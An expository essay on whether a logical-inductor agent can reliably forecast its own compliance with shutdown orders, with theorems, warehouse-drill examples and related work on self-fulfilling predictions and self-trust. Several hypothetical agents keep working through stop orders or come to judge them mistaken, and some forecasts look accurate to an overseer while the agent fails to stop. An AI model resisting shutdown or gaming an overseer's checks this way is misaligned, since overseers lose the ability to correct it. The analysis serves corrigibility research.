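Many faults follow no pattern that a fast program can find. A routine might fail in 1 percent of drills because of rare coincidences in the timing of its signals, and the agent could foresee these failures only by simulating the whole drill. The failures are determined, like the digits of π, but they look random to anyone without the time to compute them.

To make this precise, Garrabrant and colleagues use weightings. A weighting assigns each drill a number between 0 and 1, and these numbers must have an infinite total. If all the weights are 0 or 1, the weighting simply picks out an infinite selection of drills. A sequence of decidable sentences is pseudorandom with frequency p if the weighted share of true sentences tends to p under every weighting generable from the market. In other words, no fast program can pick out drills with a better or worse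 record than the rest, even if it uses the agent's own prices. Under this condition, the theorem on Learning Pseudorandom Frequencies gives

P_n(φ_n) ≈ p

If failures look random at a rate of 1 percent, the agent's forecast that the routine will work tends to 0.99. If night drills failed more often than day drills, the schedule would help predict failures, so the sequence as a whole would not be pseudorandom. The agent would instead learn separate failure rates for night and day drills.

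The trader in this proof buys shares of C_n when they cost less than 0.99 by some margin ε. About 99 percent of these shares eventually pay out, so it profits on average. Like the trader behind No Expected Net Update, it limits its unsettled bets, here to one share's worth. After enough days, its holdings are worth at least (ε/4) times the number of shares it has bought, minus one dollar, in every plausible world. If the price stayed too low in infinitely many episodes, this minimum value would grow without limit. Provability Induction is the special case in which the frequency is 1.

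A correct forecast that the agent will obey each order with probability 0.99 can be little comfort to an overseer who expects to give many orders. If failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure passes 50 percent at the 69th order and reaches about 63 percent by the 100th (1 − 0.99^100).

The 63 percent figure depends on independence, which the individual forecasts don't establish. Suppose instead that the routine fails in every drill in 1 percent of warehouse layouts and works in all the others. The first layout lasts for drills 1 to 9, the second for drills 10 to 99, the third for drills 100 to 999, and so on. On day n the agent has seen only the drills up to n/10, all of which used earlier layouts. If no fast program can tell in advance which layouts are bad, the forecast again tends to 0.99. This case needs a stronger version of the theorem, which allows for long runs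 of related outcomes. But the chance of at least one failure in 100 drills with the same layout is now only 1 percent, and in that case all 100 drills fail.

An overseer who checked these forecasts against the record would find the record confusing. When a bad layout arrives, its drills all fail, and by the end of its run they make up about 90 percent of all the drills held so far. The agent gave almost every one of them a 99 percent chance of success. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a similar sequence, in which a single hard-to-compute digit of π decides each block of sentences and every block is ten times as long as the last. A reasoner that can't predict the digits should assign each sentence a probability of 50 percent, but for long stretches its record will look badly calibrated. They also prove a calibration theorem, which shows that if the share of true sentences among those priced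 near 0.99 settles down, it settles near 0.99, but with the layouts the corresponding share never settles.

### Failures that become rare but never end

The failures may never stop, even if the forecast tends to 1. Suppose drill n fails with frequency 1/n, in a way that no fast program can predict. The stronger version of the theorem also covers rates that change over time, so the forecast tends to 1 because 1 − 1/n does.

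The failures nevertheless go on forever. If they behave like independent events, the chance that the agent obeys every order from drill 1,001 to drill 2,000 is

(1000/1001) × (1001/1002) × … × (1999/2000) = 1000/2000 = 1/2

because each numerator after the first cancels the denominator before it. The same calculation gives one half for drills 1,000,001 to 2,000,000. However long the agent has been running, there is an even chance of another failure before the number of drills doubles.

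The agent can't become permanently certain of its compliance in this case. If it priced C_n at exactly one dollar from some day onwards, a trader could sell one share in each episode, breaking even whenever the agent stopped and gaining a dollar whenever it didn't. But the forecast can get arbitrarily close to 1 with infinitely many failures still ahead.

### One order on one day

Everything so far concerns long runs of drills. But an overseer who gives a stop order because something has gone wrong needs the routine to work, and the agent's forecast to be right, on that particular day.

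The logical induction criterion guarantees nothing about any particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove this in a theorem called Closure under Finite Perturbations, which states that if two markets have the same prices on all but finitely many days, either both are logical inductors or neither is. In their example, a logical inductor remains one even if someone sets all its probabilities to zero on the 23rd day.

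We can overwrite a logical inductor's beliefs about shutdown on far more than one day, and by the theorem the result will still satisfy the criterion. Suppose the last of drills 1 to 100,000 falls on day 1,000,000, and the stopping routine fails in all of them. On each of the first million days, we set the probability of compliance in every one of these drills to 1. The agent is then certain that it will stop and wrong every time, and the records of its failures don't change its beliefs. From day 1,000,001, its beliefs are those of the original inductor.

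To prove the theorem, suppose some trader exploits the original market. We can build a second trader for the altered market that follows the same strategy but looks up the original prices for the first million days in a stored table. From day 1,000,001 the two traders place identical orders at identical prices, so their holdings can differ only by what they gained or lost in the first million days, which is a fixed amount. If the first trader's possible losses are limited and its possible gains unlimited, the same is true of the second. The argument also works in the other direction, so one market is exploitable exactly when the other is.

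A trader could profit from the false certainty by selling one share of C_n for a dollar on each day n, and would be 100,000 dollars ahead once the records of all the drills were in. This would not count as exploitation, which requires unlimited gains. The No Expected Net Update theorem does not reveal the error either, because the early and late forecasts for each of these drills are both 1 and so agree.

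Nobody would build an agent like this on purpose, and the theorem doesn't imply that the algorithm described earlier would behave this way. It does mean that an overseer can't infer anything about a forecast on a given day just from knowing that the agent is a logical inductor. The order in which traders join the algorithm's pool is also arbitrary, and it could produce long periods of error. Suppose the first trader able to spot a certain flaw in the stopping routine is number ten million on the list. It has no effect on prices for almost ten million days, and when it joins, its copies have a combined weight of only 2^(−10,000,000). A different ordering might put it near the top, but the criterion gives no reason to prefer one ordering over another.

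### How long the wait can be

Garrabrant and colleagues show that no general method can supply the date when the unreliable period ends. An overseer who had that date could run the agent in a safe setting until then and rely on its forecasts afterwards.

Suppose f is a function that takes a sentence φ and a margin ε and gives a day after which, if φ is provable, its probability always stays above 1 − ε. They prove that no program can compute f, provided the background theory can describe computations. If a program could, we could use it to decide whether any given sentence φ is provable, by running two searches side by side:

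- The first search looks through all possible proofs and answers "yes" if it finds a proof of φ.
- The second search looks for a whole number b and a day n later than f(φ, 1/b) on which the probability of φ is at most 1 − 1/b, and answers "no" if it finds them.

If φ is provable, the first search eventually succeeds, and the second never does, because its success would mean f was wrong. If φ is not provable, the first search never succeeds, but the second does. The probability of an unprovable sentence converges to some value below 1, by a theorem called Non-Dogmatism, so for some b it is below 1 − 1/b on all sufficiently late days. The second search eventually finds one of those days. Running both searches would therefore decide whether φ is provable. But no program can decide provability for every sentence in such a theory, so no program can compute f.

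Non-Dogmatism has its own proof. If the probability of an unprovable sentence converged to 1, a trader could sell one share at a price above 50 cents, another above 75 cents, another above 87.5 cents, and so on. If the sentence is true, these sales lose at most 50 cents, 25 cents, 12.5 cents and so on, or a dollar in total. But because the sentence is unprovable, there is always a plausible world in which it is false, and in that world the trader's gains grow without limit.

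The result about waiting times rules out only a computable bound that works for every sentence, including sentences that no program can settle. The overseer can settle each of the sentences C_1, C_2, C_3 and so on by running the drill. The proof therefore leaves open whether someone could compute a bound for a particular logical inductor and a particular stopping routine. But the logical induction criterion doesn't provide such a bound, and waiting for the drill's result defeats the purpose of a forecast.

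Even a moderate number of days could take an enormous amount of computing. For each list of prices it tries, the algorithm must calculate the pool's gain under every way of assigning true or false to the traded sentences. With 100 sentences there are 2^100 assignments, or about 10^30. Garrabrant and colleagues write that logical inductors have "abysmal runtime and uncomputable convergence bounds". They expect a trade-off between the time needed to compute each day's prices and the number of days the prices take to converge, but leave its size as an open question.

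The post *logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes* calls the restriction to polynomial-time traders rather arbitrary. It proves that an ordinary logical inductor's prices on a sparse selection of days form an inductor that can withstand exponential-time traders, which have far longer to look for mistakes. Anyone who can wait can therefore use prices that meet a more demanding standard of accuracy, but an agent facing a stop order can't postpone it until one of those days.

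### When the first failure is the last

The learning theorems all depend on repetition. If the agent's forecasts are wrong in episode after episode, a trader makes unlimited profits, so a logical inductor must eventually stop making the same mistake, but it can make it many times first. Garrabrant and colleagues don't discuss irreversible losses. Under their definition of exploitation, though, the criterion permits an error that happens only once, even if the loss is irreversible, because traders make only a finite profit from it.

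Suppose the agent predicts that it will obey its first real stop order, but then keeps working and causes a fire that destroys the warehouse. There is no second order for it to learn from. The size of the loss also doesn't affect the market, because a trader who sold a share of compliance gains at most a dollar whether the failure scratches a pallet or destroys the building.

Holding harmless drills first helps if the real order resembles the drills, but the theorems can't establish that it does. Suppose the vehicles run empty in every drill but are fully loaded when the real order comes, and the routine can't stop a loaded vehicle in time. Then C_n is provable for every drill and false for the real order. The forecasts still tend to 1, because a single exception doesn't affect a limit. The exception doesn't make the sequence any less pseudorandom either, because a weighting must have an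 infinite total and one that picks out a single order has a total of 1.

If the overseer gave infinitely many real orders with loaded vehicles, the agent would learn to forecast them separately, but it could be wrong about any finite number of them first.

An overseer could instead include loaded vehicles in the drills, in a place where a failure does no damage. The important case would then belong to a long and harmless series. This works for differences the overseer has thought of, so it depends on the overseer's knowledge of the warehouse rather than on the agent's beliefs.

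### A standard for practical methods

The usual defence of logical induction is that it was never meant to tell anyone what to believe on a particular day. Asymptotic results are common in theoretical computer science, and they can show that a goal is achievable in principle before anyone knows how to achieve it efficiently. Garrabrant and colleagues make this point by comparing logical induction with Solomonoff's theory. His ideal predictor considers every computable hypothesis, gives simpler ones more weight, and increases the weight of those that predict well. Statistics and machine learning widely use the same basic scheme of consulting many experts, rewarding accuracy and penalising complexity.

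Garrabrant and colleagues hope that logical induction will provide a similar scheme for reasoning about logical facts, with traders as the experts. A practical version might cover a limited subject, use a modest collection of very fast traders, and find approximately stable prices with standard numerical methods such as gradient descent. In 2016 they wrote that the performance of such a system still had to be tested empirically. They also argue that reliable systems will be easier to build if designers can relate their approximations to an ideal known to behave well.

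In an online discussion of the theory, a critic posting as IAFF User 240 doubted that the ideal would contribute much. The critic was not necessarily pessimistic about a faster version with a well-chosen ordering of traders, but thought that if it worked, it would be for reasons beyond meeting the logical induction criterion. In the critic's view, the criterion might serve at most as a sanity check, and possibly not the right one, because a method that performs well in limited time could need to make some of the errors the criterion forbids.

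The critic's first point is hard to dispute for forecasts of shutdown. Closure under Finite Perturbations makes the criterion compatible with any record of forecasts over the first million days. If a practical system accurately forecast its compliance during its first hundred drills, that would be because of the choice of traders, their weights and the similarity between the drills. Its designers would have to show this directly. Logical induction could still help them decide what to build and identify errors that no good system should keep making.

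### Cheaper guarantees from bounded inductive rationality

Some later work gives firmer guarantees with much less computation, though for a less ambitious task. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) describes agents that make decisions as well as forecasts. In each round the agent chooses from a set of options and estimates the reward it will get, a number between 0 and 1. It can consult a list of hypotheses, each of which pairs a recommended option with a promised reward.

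A boundedly rational inductive agent must meet two requirements. First, it must not overestimate its rewards on average in the long run. Second, if a hypothesis predicts a higher reward than the agent does in infinitely many rounds, the agent must justify rejecting it by testing it. The agent must follow the hypothesis's recommendation in infinitely many test rounds, and the rewards in those rounds must fall short of the predictions by a total that grows without limit.

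Oesterheld and colleagues construct such an agent by holding an auction in each round. Every hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the money it has. The highest bidder pays its bid, chooses the agent's action and receives the reward. Its bid becomes the agent's estimate. A hypothesis that promises too much therefore loses money and can no longer bid high. Each hypothesis also receives a small allowance every round, so that none is permanently shut out. In one version, the ith hypothesis receives 1/(n·i²) in round n.

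This takes far less computation than searching for a fixed point. The agent needs only slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it consults. It needs the extra time because otherwise one of them could compute the agent's choice in every round, recommend a different option and predict the maximum reward for it. The agent would then never test that hypothesis, which would violate the second requirement.

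The auction also yields an explicit limit on overconfidence. The sum of the agent's estimates minus the sum of its rewards can never be greater than the total allowance paid out so far. We can apply this to the warehouse by giving the agent a single option, which is to run its stopping routine, and a reward of 1 if it stops and 0 if it doesn't. Its estimate then serves as a forecast of its compliance, although it makes this forecast when the order arrives and not long before. With the allowance above, the total paid out by round T is at most about 1.64 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/T), which gives the following limits:

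| Drills so far | Limit on net overestimation | Average per drill |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | no effective limit |
| 100 | 8.5 | 0.085 |
| 1,000 | 12.3 | 0.012 |
| 1,000,000 | 23.7 | 0.00002 |

If this agent were certain of stopping in each of its first 100 drills, it could fail in at most eight of them. Over a million drills, the maximum would be 23. A logical inductor could be just as certain and fail in all million. However, the limit applies to the net total, so if the agent underestimates its chances in some drills and then stops, it can be wrongly certain in more drills later.

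The limit doesn't stop the agent from being too pessimistic, and it's too high to affect the first drill, where the agent could overestimate by at most 1 and the limit is 1.6. Oesterheld and colleagues don't claim otherwise. They argue that no theory could tell an agent how best to use a fixed amount of computing on an arbitrary problem, and they require good behaviour only in the long run. For example, an agent betting on remote binary digits of π must learn to treat them as even odds, but it doesn't have to start that way. They also leave open whether their requirements could be modified to imply coherence properties like those of logical inductors, so the theorems on self-trust can't be assumed to hold for their agents.

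Another problem arises when the agent can choose whether to stop. Suppose that stopping always earns a reward of 0.9, and one hypothesis correctly promises this. The first hypothesis on the list recommends that the agent keep working and promises a reward of 1, but the overseer gives no reward for continuing. The agent disobeys a stop order whenever the second requirement makes it test the first hypothesis.

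Each test leaves the hypothesis out of money, but its allowance accumulates. It can outbid its rival again once the number of rounds reaches about two and a half times what it was at that test. The agent disobeys roughly fifteen times in the first million rounds and never entirely stops disobeying. A designer could prevent this by leaving out every hypothesis that recommends continuing to work despite a stop order. The agent would then obey because it had no alternative, without needing to learn that obeying is worthwhile.

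## An agent whose compliance depends on its own forecast

So far, the warehouse routine has not used the agent's forecast, so the forecast couldn't affect whether the agent stopped. A sensible safety measure can easily make the forecast matter. For example, an overseer might use an external cut-off only when the agent doubts that it will comply. The truth of C_n then depends on P_n(C_n), the price that is supposed to predict it.

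### A fallback that defeats the forecast

Suppose the agent uses its forecast on day n to decide how it will stop in drill n. If P_n(C_n) is below 0.8, it hands the stop to an external cut-off that always works. If the forecast is 0.8 or more, it relies on its own routine, which is faulty and always fails. Therefore

C_n is true if and only if P_n(C_n) < 0.8

This sentence refers to its own probability. Gödel's diagonal lemma guarantees that such sentences exist, and a program can refer to its own source code in a similar way.

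The agent's forecast of whether it will stop affects the outcome, always in a way that makes the forecast inaccurate. If it gives itself a 0.95 probability of stopping, it relies on its own routine and fails to stop. If it forecasts 0.30, the cut-off stops it. It stops every time at a forecast of 0.79 and never at 0.80.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove a theorem called Paradox Resistance about such sentences. If a sentence is true exactly when its own price on day n is below p, for a fixed fraction p between 0 and 1, then the price tends to p as n grows. They don't discuss shutdown, but the theorem applies to these drills if the background theory can prove the equivalence for every n. The agent's forecast of its own compliance then tends to 0.8.

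Like the proof of Introspection, this proof multiplies a bet by a ramp. The bet is against C_n, and the ramp is 0 when the forecast is 0.8 or more and reaches 1 when the forecast is 1/n below 0.8. The product is always worthless, so its price must tend to zero. But if the forecast kept returning to 0.75, the ramp would be 1 on those days after day 20, and the product would cost 25 cents. A bet on C_n, multiplied by a ramp that rises from 0 as the forecast climbs above 0.8, similarly rules out forecasts that keep returning to 0.85.

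### How the price settles near 80 cents

Traders order fewer shares as the price approaches 80 cents, because their orders must vary continuously with the price. The profit on each share doesn't shrink to zero. A share bought at 79 cents still pays a dollar, and the seller of a share at 81 cents still owes nothing.

Suppose two traders are active on day 50. One buys a whole share at 78 cents or less, gradually less above that, and nothing at 80 cents or more. The other sells nothing at 80 cents or less, gradually more above that, and a whole share at 82 cents or more. Neither trades at exactly 80 cents, so the market can settle there. The forecast is then 0.8, and the agent fails because this is not below 0.8.

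A third trader responds to these failures by selling a tenth of a share at any price. The market now settles at 79.8 cents, where the first trader buys that tenth of a share. This puts the forecast just below 0.8, so the agent stops and the third trader loses about 2 cents. If the third trader quits selling, the price returns to 80 cents and the failures resume. The same sale earns about 8 cents when the agent fails to stop, so the strategy breaks even if the agent stops in 80 percent of drills.

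The same thing happens with the full pool of traders. Garrabrant and colleagues describe the price as ending up so close to 80 cents that traders can't tell whether it is above or below.

### Which drills fail

A theorem called Recurring Unbiasedness implies that the average difference between these forecasts and the outcomes of the drills so far has zero as a limit point, meaning that it comes arbitrarily close to zero again and again. Here a stop counts as 1 and a failure as 0. Since the forecasts tend to 0.8, the share of drills in which the agent stops has 0.8 as a limit point.

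This is weaker than saying that the share of stops settles at 0.8, because the share could drift away for long periods and return. Garrabrant and colleagues prove a stronger result for selections of drills spaced far enough apart that a fast program can work out each outcome before the agent must forecast the next. On such a selection, the share settles at 0.8.

Recurring Unbiasedness also holds for any infinite selection of drills that is generable from the market. Suppose a fast program could select infinitely many drills in which the agent always stopped. The forecasts would average close to 0.8 and the outcomes would average 1, so the difference would settle at −0.2, contradicting the theorem. The same argument rules out a selection in which the agent always failed to stop.

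An overseer who reads the exact forecast on day n can still tell which drills the agent will pass. The agent will stop if the forecast is 0.7999997 but fail to stop if it is 0.8000003. This is consistent with the theorem, which covers only selections that vary continuously with prices, because the overseer is using a sharp threshold. Rounding both forecasts to 0.80 would hide the difference.

The forecast also gives the overseer no information about the quality of the routine, because its limiting value depends only on the chosen threshold. If the designer raised the threshold from 0.8 to 0.99, the forecast would tend to 0.99 and the agent would fail in about 1 percent of drills, in the same limit-point sense, even though its own routine would still never work. The forecast therefore doesn't do what the designer meant it to do, which was to identify the drills in which the routine was trustworthy.

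### A forecast that makes itself true

A forecast can also bring about the outcome it predicts. Suppose the agent prepares for a drill only if it expects to stop. If its forecast on day n is above 0.5, it schedules light loads and low speeds, and the routine works. Otherwise, it schedules full loads at full speed, which the routine can't stop. Now

C_n is true if and only if P_n(C_n) > 0.5

Paradox Resistance doesn't cover this case, so the following analysis is an inference from the logical induction criterion.

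If the forecast is close to 1, the agent stops, and a share that costs almost a dollar pays a dollar. If the forecast is close to 0, the agent fails to stop, and a share that costs almost nothing pays nothing. In either case, no trader can gain more than a tiny amount per share. But a forecast that stayed at 0.7 would give buyers 30 cents a share, and one that stayed at 0.3 would give sellers 30 cents a share. The criterion therefore rules out forecasts that stay at 0.7 or 0.3, but it doesn't favour 1 over 0.

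The difference from the self-defeating case lies in how the traders' combined order responds to the price. There, traders who understand the drill buy when the price is low and sell when it is high, which pushes it towards 80 cents. Here, they buy when it is above 50 cents and sell when it is below. Suppose that the pool's order is twice the gap between the price and 50 cents, with negative orders meaning sales. The market can then settle at three prices:

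- At one dollar, the pool buys a share but can't profit from it.
- At zero, the pool sells a share and can't profit from that either.
- At 50 cents, the pool orders nothing.

The order in which the algorithm searches through lists of prices could therefore affect whether the vehicles stop. If the algorithm kept choosing prices very close to 50 cents, the agent would stop in about half the drills.

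An agent whose forecasts of its own compliance settle at 0 forecasts very accurately, since it expects not to comply and then doesn't. It also satisfies the self-trust theorems, because its early and late forecasts agree. An overseer who checked only the accuracy and consistency of its forecasts would find nothing wrong.

The discussion of the post *complete feedback* raises the same problem with an example. Suppose a system does whatever it expects itself to do. If it expects to stand up, it stands up, and if it expects to stay seated, it stays seated. Either way its expectation is correct, so it has no error to learn from. One participant points out that the original work on logical induction doesn't specify how to choose between such self-fulfilling expectations.

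The post proposes that an AI's trainer should be able to insert any trader into the market. In the warehouse, the trainer could add one that buys 1.5 shares of C_n at any price. Its order and the pool's then add up to a positive total at every price, so the market can settle only at one dollar. The agent prepares for the drill and stops, and the inserted trader gets its money back. The trader needs a budget large enough to cover all the shares still awaiting a result. If the routine were simply broken, it would lose its stake in every drill and eventually run out of money. The trader can therefore determine which of two self-fulfilling forecasts the market makes, but it can't sustain a false one.

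### Published work on self-fulfilling predictions

Economists and sociologists studied this problem long before anyone applied it to AI. As Perdomo (2025) recounts in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate public forecasts of the economy are generally impossible because people react to them. In 1954, Herbert Simon and, separately, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani used fixed-point theorems to show that a forecast can still be correct after it is published. According to *Performative Prediction* (2023), this requires only that the outcome depend continuously on the forecast.

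The self-defeating drill lacks this continuity, since its outcome jumps at 0.8. A logical inductor can still handle the drill because its traders respond continuously, even though the warehouse doesn't. Perdomo instead has the forecaster draw each forecast at random from a suitable distribution. The forecaster's average error on a chosen set of statistical tests then shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of observations, even if the outcome jumps. In the warehouse, a forecaster could announce 0.79 four times out of five and 0.80 otherwise. The agent would then stop in 80 percent of drills, and the average forecast would be 0.792.

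Perdomo also shows that a forecast can pass such tests and still be poor. In one example, the forecasts match the average outcome under every test, yet explain none of the variation in outcomes and have the largest possible squared error. In the self-fulfilling drill, a forecast near 0.5 has an average squared error of about 0.25, so it is worse by this measure than a forecast of 0 or 1. But forecasts of 0 and 1 both have an error of zero, so squared error can't distinguish the safe solution from the dangerous one.

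Other ways of producing forecasts have the same problem. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) finds that prediction markets and several standard learning methods lead to forecasts that are self-consistent or close to it. Such a forecast may still not be the one an overseer would want.

Heitzig (2026) warns in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* that a system allowed to pick any self-consistent answer could learn to pick whichever leads to outcomes it favours. Heitzig therefore proposes that the system report a set of probabilities built by a fixed rule. The set starts with the event's probability if the system gives no answer. The rule then adds the probability that would result from announcing each possible selection from the set so far, and repeats this until no new probabilities appear.

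This rule can return the dangerous answer for the warehouse. If an agent with no forecast makes no preparations and so fails, the set starts with 0. Announcing 0 also leads to failure, so the final report is just 0. In Heitzig's example, a founder asks about her startup's chance of success, and 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 would each be correct if announced. Her chance is 0.4 if she gets no answer, and the resulting set contains 0.1 but neither of the higher values. A variant of the rule includes every self-consistent forecast from the start. For the warehouse it would report both 0 and 1, which at least shows the overseer that the outcome is open.

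Heitzig suggests that a safety check could use the highest probability of harm in such a set. Because the set for compliance contains both 0 and 1, the check would stop the agent from proceeding. Heitzig also describes a proposal from the Scientist AI programme, which aims to build systems that predict without pursuing goals. When several forecasts are self-consistent, a separate component may select the one with the lower predicted harm. In the warehouse, both forecasts are equally accurate, so the component would select the one near 1 because it is safer.

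### Conditions on the later forecast

In both examples the agent acts on its forecast from day n. It could instead wait until the day of the drill and use P_f(n)(C_n). A designer might then impose the rule "proceed without the external cut-off only if later confidence is at least 0.95". If the agent's own routine always fails and the cut-off always works, then

C_n is true if and only if P_f(n)(C_n) < 0.95

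The argument for Paradox Resistance shows that the agent's forecast on day f(n) tends to 0.95, and No Expected Net Update implies that its forecast on day n does too. The agent fails to comply exactly when the later forecast is at least 0.95, so on day n it gives that outcome a probability of about 0.05.

A version of Self-Trust with a sharp threshold would require the agent to think it at least 95 percent likely that it will stop, given that its later forecast is at least 0.95. The agent gives such a forecast a probability of about 0.05, so it would have to give the combination of that forecast and stopping a probability of at least about 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. But the background theory can prove for every n that the two don't happen together, so a logical inductor gives the combination a probability that tends to zero. Sharp Self-Trust is therefore false. Garrabrant and colleagues use the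 same construction, with a threshold of 0.5, to explain why their theorem needs a graded threshold.

With a ramp of width 0.01, a later forecast of 0.9501 gets a weight of only 0.01. If such forecasts have a total probability of about 5 percent, the right side of the inequality is 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.01, or about 0.0005. The left side is still zero, but the gap between the two sides vanishes as the later forecast approaches 0.95. Because the ramp may narrow over time, the agent must expect its later forecast to exceed 0.95 by an ever smaller fraction of the ramp's width.

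The agent's answers therefore depend on how precisely the overseer phrases the question. If the overseer asks how likely the agent is to stop, supposing that its later forecast is at least 0.95, the agent should answer that it almost certainly won't. If the overseer supposes only that the later forecast is extremely close to 0.95, on either side, the agent should answer about 95 percent.

The rule has the opposite of the effect the designer intended. It lets the agent proceed without the cut-off in about 5 percent of drills, and the agent fails in every one of those drills. Self-Trust can't be used to predict these failures, because it concerns graded conditions and the rule uses a sharp one.

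Making the rule gradual doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the agent decides at random whether to rely on its own routine, with a probability that rises linearly from 0 at a forecast of 0.95 to 1 at 0.97. The only self-consistent forecast is then about 0.951, at which the agent relies on the routine 4.9 percent of the time. The forecast is now an accurate probability for each drill, but the agent fails almost as often as before.

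A better rule would forecast R_n, the sentence "the agent's own routine would stop the vehicles if it ran in drill n". The agent can settle R_n by simulating the routine, whichever mechanism it uses in the drill. Heitzig objects to hypothetical questions of this kind when the outcome depends on how people react to the answer, because the answer then describes a situation that won't occur. Here the forecast affects only which mechanism the agent uses, not whether the routine works.

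If the routine always fails, every R_n is refutable, so by Provability Induction the forecast of R_n tends to 0. After finitely many mistakes, the agent uses the cut-off for every stop. In the self-fulfilling warehouse this change wouldn't be enough, because the routine's success depends on loads and speeds that the agent sets according to its forecast. The designer would also have to make the agent prepare for every drill, regardless of its forecast.

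## An agent that expects to judge the stop order mistaken

In the drills so far, nothing depended on whether the agent thought stopping was a good idea, but a capable agent will have an opinion about that. Let M_n be the sentence "obeying the order in episode n is a mistake by the agent's goals". To make M_n a logical sentence like C_n, we can specify two computations, one in which the agent stops when ordered and one in which it keeps working, and a fixed rule for scoring the results. M_n is true if the second computation scores higher. At most one of these scenarios happens, but a program can write down both computations, so the sentences M_1, M_2, ... form an efficiently computable sequence.

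Self-Trust therefore applies to them, though this is an inference, since Garrabrant and colleagues don't discuss goals or orders.

### How a later objection becomes a present one

Suppose that on day 5 the warehouse agent gives M_5 a probability of 0.30. The order is due on day 50, in the middle of a delivery whose importance the agent hasn't yet worked out. It sees a 25 percent chance that the analysis will raise its probability for M_5 to 0.96, and a 75 percent chance that the analysis will lower it to 0.08. The average is 0.24 + 0.06 = 0.30, as No Expected Net Update requires. (As before, the figures stand for days late enough for the errors to be negligible.)

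Self-Trust with a threshold of 0.95 implies that if the agent supposes it will assign probability 0.96 on day 50 to the order being a mistake, then under that supposition it must already think a mistake at least 95 percent likely. If it learned on day 5 that the analysis would come out this way, it would have its case for resisting 45 days before the order. Even without being told, if it were 99 percent sure of ending up at 0.96, its probability for M_5 today would already be at least 0.95.

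A logical inductor can't keep treating the foreseen objection as a warning in episode after episode, though an overseer might hope it would. The agent would be reasoning that if it ever becomes convinced it should ignore a stop order, its thinking has probably gone wrong. People reason this way when they hand over their car keys before the first drink. But to reason this way about M_n, the agent would have to think M_n unlikely while supposing that it will later think M_n likely, and a trader could profit from repeated episodes of this just as from the distrustful agent described earlier.

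The theorem applies equally to the negations of the sentences M_n, so it doesn't favour resistance. The present self finds convincing whichever case the later self will find convincing.

Self-Trust leaves one gap, because an agent could still regard its objections as signs of error if it expected them less and less often. The condition compares two products, and the probability that the agent will come to hold the later belief is a factor in both. If objections become rarer, for example with probability 1/n in episode n, both products tend to zero and the inequality holds whatever the agent thinks of those objections.

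### Trusting a later self's beliefs, goals and actions

An agent that trusts its future self might expect that self to have accurate beliefs, share its current goals, or act in line with those beliefs and goals. The self-trust theorems cover only the accuracy of its beliefs.

In *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute imagines someone offering you a pill that would make you want to murder people. Your later self would enjoy the murders, but you would still refuse the pill because you object to killing. The example separates beliefs from goals, since you could refuse without doubting any of your later self's beliefs.

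The same thing can happen to the warehouse agent if a fault changes its goals between day 5 and day 50. The later agent will judge the order by a new scoring rule. "Obeying is a mistake by the new goals" is a different sentence from M_5. Self-Trust leads the day-5 agent to accept this sentence if it supposes that its later self will, but accepting it gives the agent no reason to resist the order, because the agent doesn't have the new goals. The day-5 agent may even want the overseer to stop the later agent.

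A logical inductor makes no decisions, so the agent's beliefs alone don't determine whether it complies. Suppose its probability for M_5 has reached 0.96 by day 50. If its stopping routine cuts the power without using that probability, the vehicles stop anyway. If the agent instead refuses any order it thinks is probably a mistake, they keep moving. On day 5, an agent with a reliable routine should forecast its compliance at close to 1 in the first case and at 0.75 in the second, even though its beliefs about M_5 are the same in both.

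An overseer who wants a corrigible agent needs the forecast of C_n to stay high even conditional on the agent coming to believe M_n. No theorem about logical inductors ensures this or rules it out. In discussions of self-modification, trusting a successor often means not wanting to modify it, which depends on the successor's beliefs, goals and actions together.

### Reflection and its counterexamples

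Philosophers have long argued about when a person should defer to their own later opinions. The best-known proposal is the Reflection principle, which Bas van Fraassen put forward in 1984:

P_now(φ | P_later(φ) = t) = t

If you suppose that tomorrow you will be 70 percent sure of φ, then under that supposition you should be 70 percent sure of it now.

In one standard counterexample to Reflection, you learn that your drink contains a drug that will make you certain, within the hour, that you can fly. Given that you will be certain, Reflection requires you to be certain now, even though the drug is no evidence that you can fly. Another counterexample involves forgetting. You know you are eating spaghetti tonight, but in a year you will have forgotten this dinner. If you eat spaghetti one night in ten, you will then give a probability of about 10 percent to having eaten it tonight. Reflection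 requires you to give it that same probability now, even though you know what you are eating.

The later belief doesn't come from learning more in either case. *Evidence* (Dorst, 2016) therefore states such principles only for a later body of evidence at least as informed as the present one. A logical inductor meets a similar condition by construction, because its deductive process never withdraws a theorem.

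Tampering could still affect the machine that runs the inductor, much as a drug affects a person's judgment. Suppose the agent expects that on day 50 an intruder will change the probability stored in its memory for M_5 to 0.99. In the theorems, P_50(M_5) is the number that the original program would output, and the machine will no longer be running that program. The agent can therefore trust P_50(M_5) and still distrust the number it expects to find in its memory. The post *Legitimate Deliberation* draws a related distinction between trusting an AI's conclusion for good reason and accepting it because the AI is persuasive. An agent can dismiss an objection to a stop order on the grounds that it was planted, but those grounds don't apply to an objection that the agent expects to reach by its own undisturbed computation.

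### Dorst's Trust principle

Reflection also fails for people whose beliefs nobody has tampered with. Dorst describes three engineers who share the same evidence about whether a plane is safe. Lois gives it a probability of 0.5, Mil 0.7 and Hiedi 0.9. They know that at least one of them has judged the evidence correctly, but Mil isn't sure who. If she learns that 0.7 was the correct judgement, Reflection requires her to stay at 0.7. But she has also learned that Hiedi was wrong. Mil's probability had been as high as 0.7 partly because she respected Hiedi's judgement, so she should now lower it to 0.6.

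Dorst's replacement, called Trust, uses a threshold instead of an exact value. In its simplest form it is

P_now(φ | P_later(φ) ≥ t) ≥ t

The full principle also applies after both sides have learned any further piece of information. The later version of Dorst's *Evidence* explains why the threshold matters. Learning that an expert's probability is at least t can only suggest that it is higher than you thought, which can't count against φ if the expert's opinions track the truth. But learning that the probability lies within a range can count against φ, because the range also has an upper limit. If Mil had learned only that the correct probability was at least 0.7, she would have ruled out Lois's figure and become more confident.

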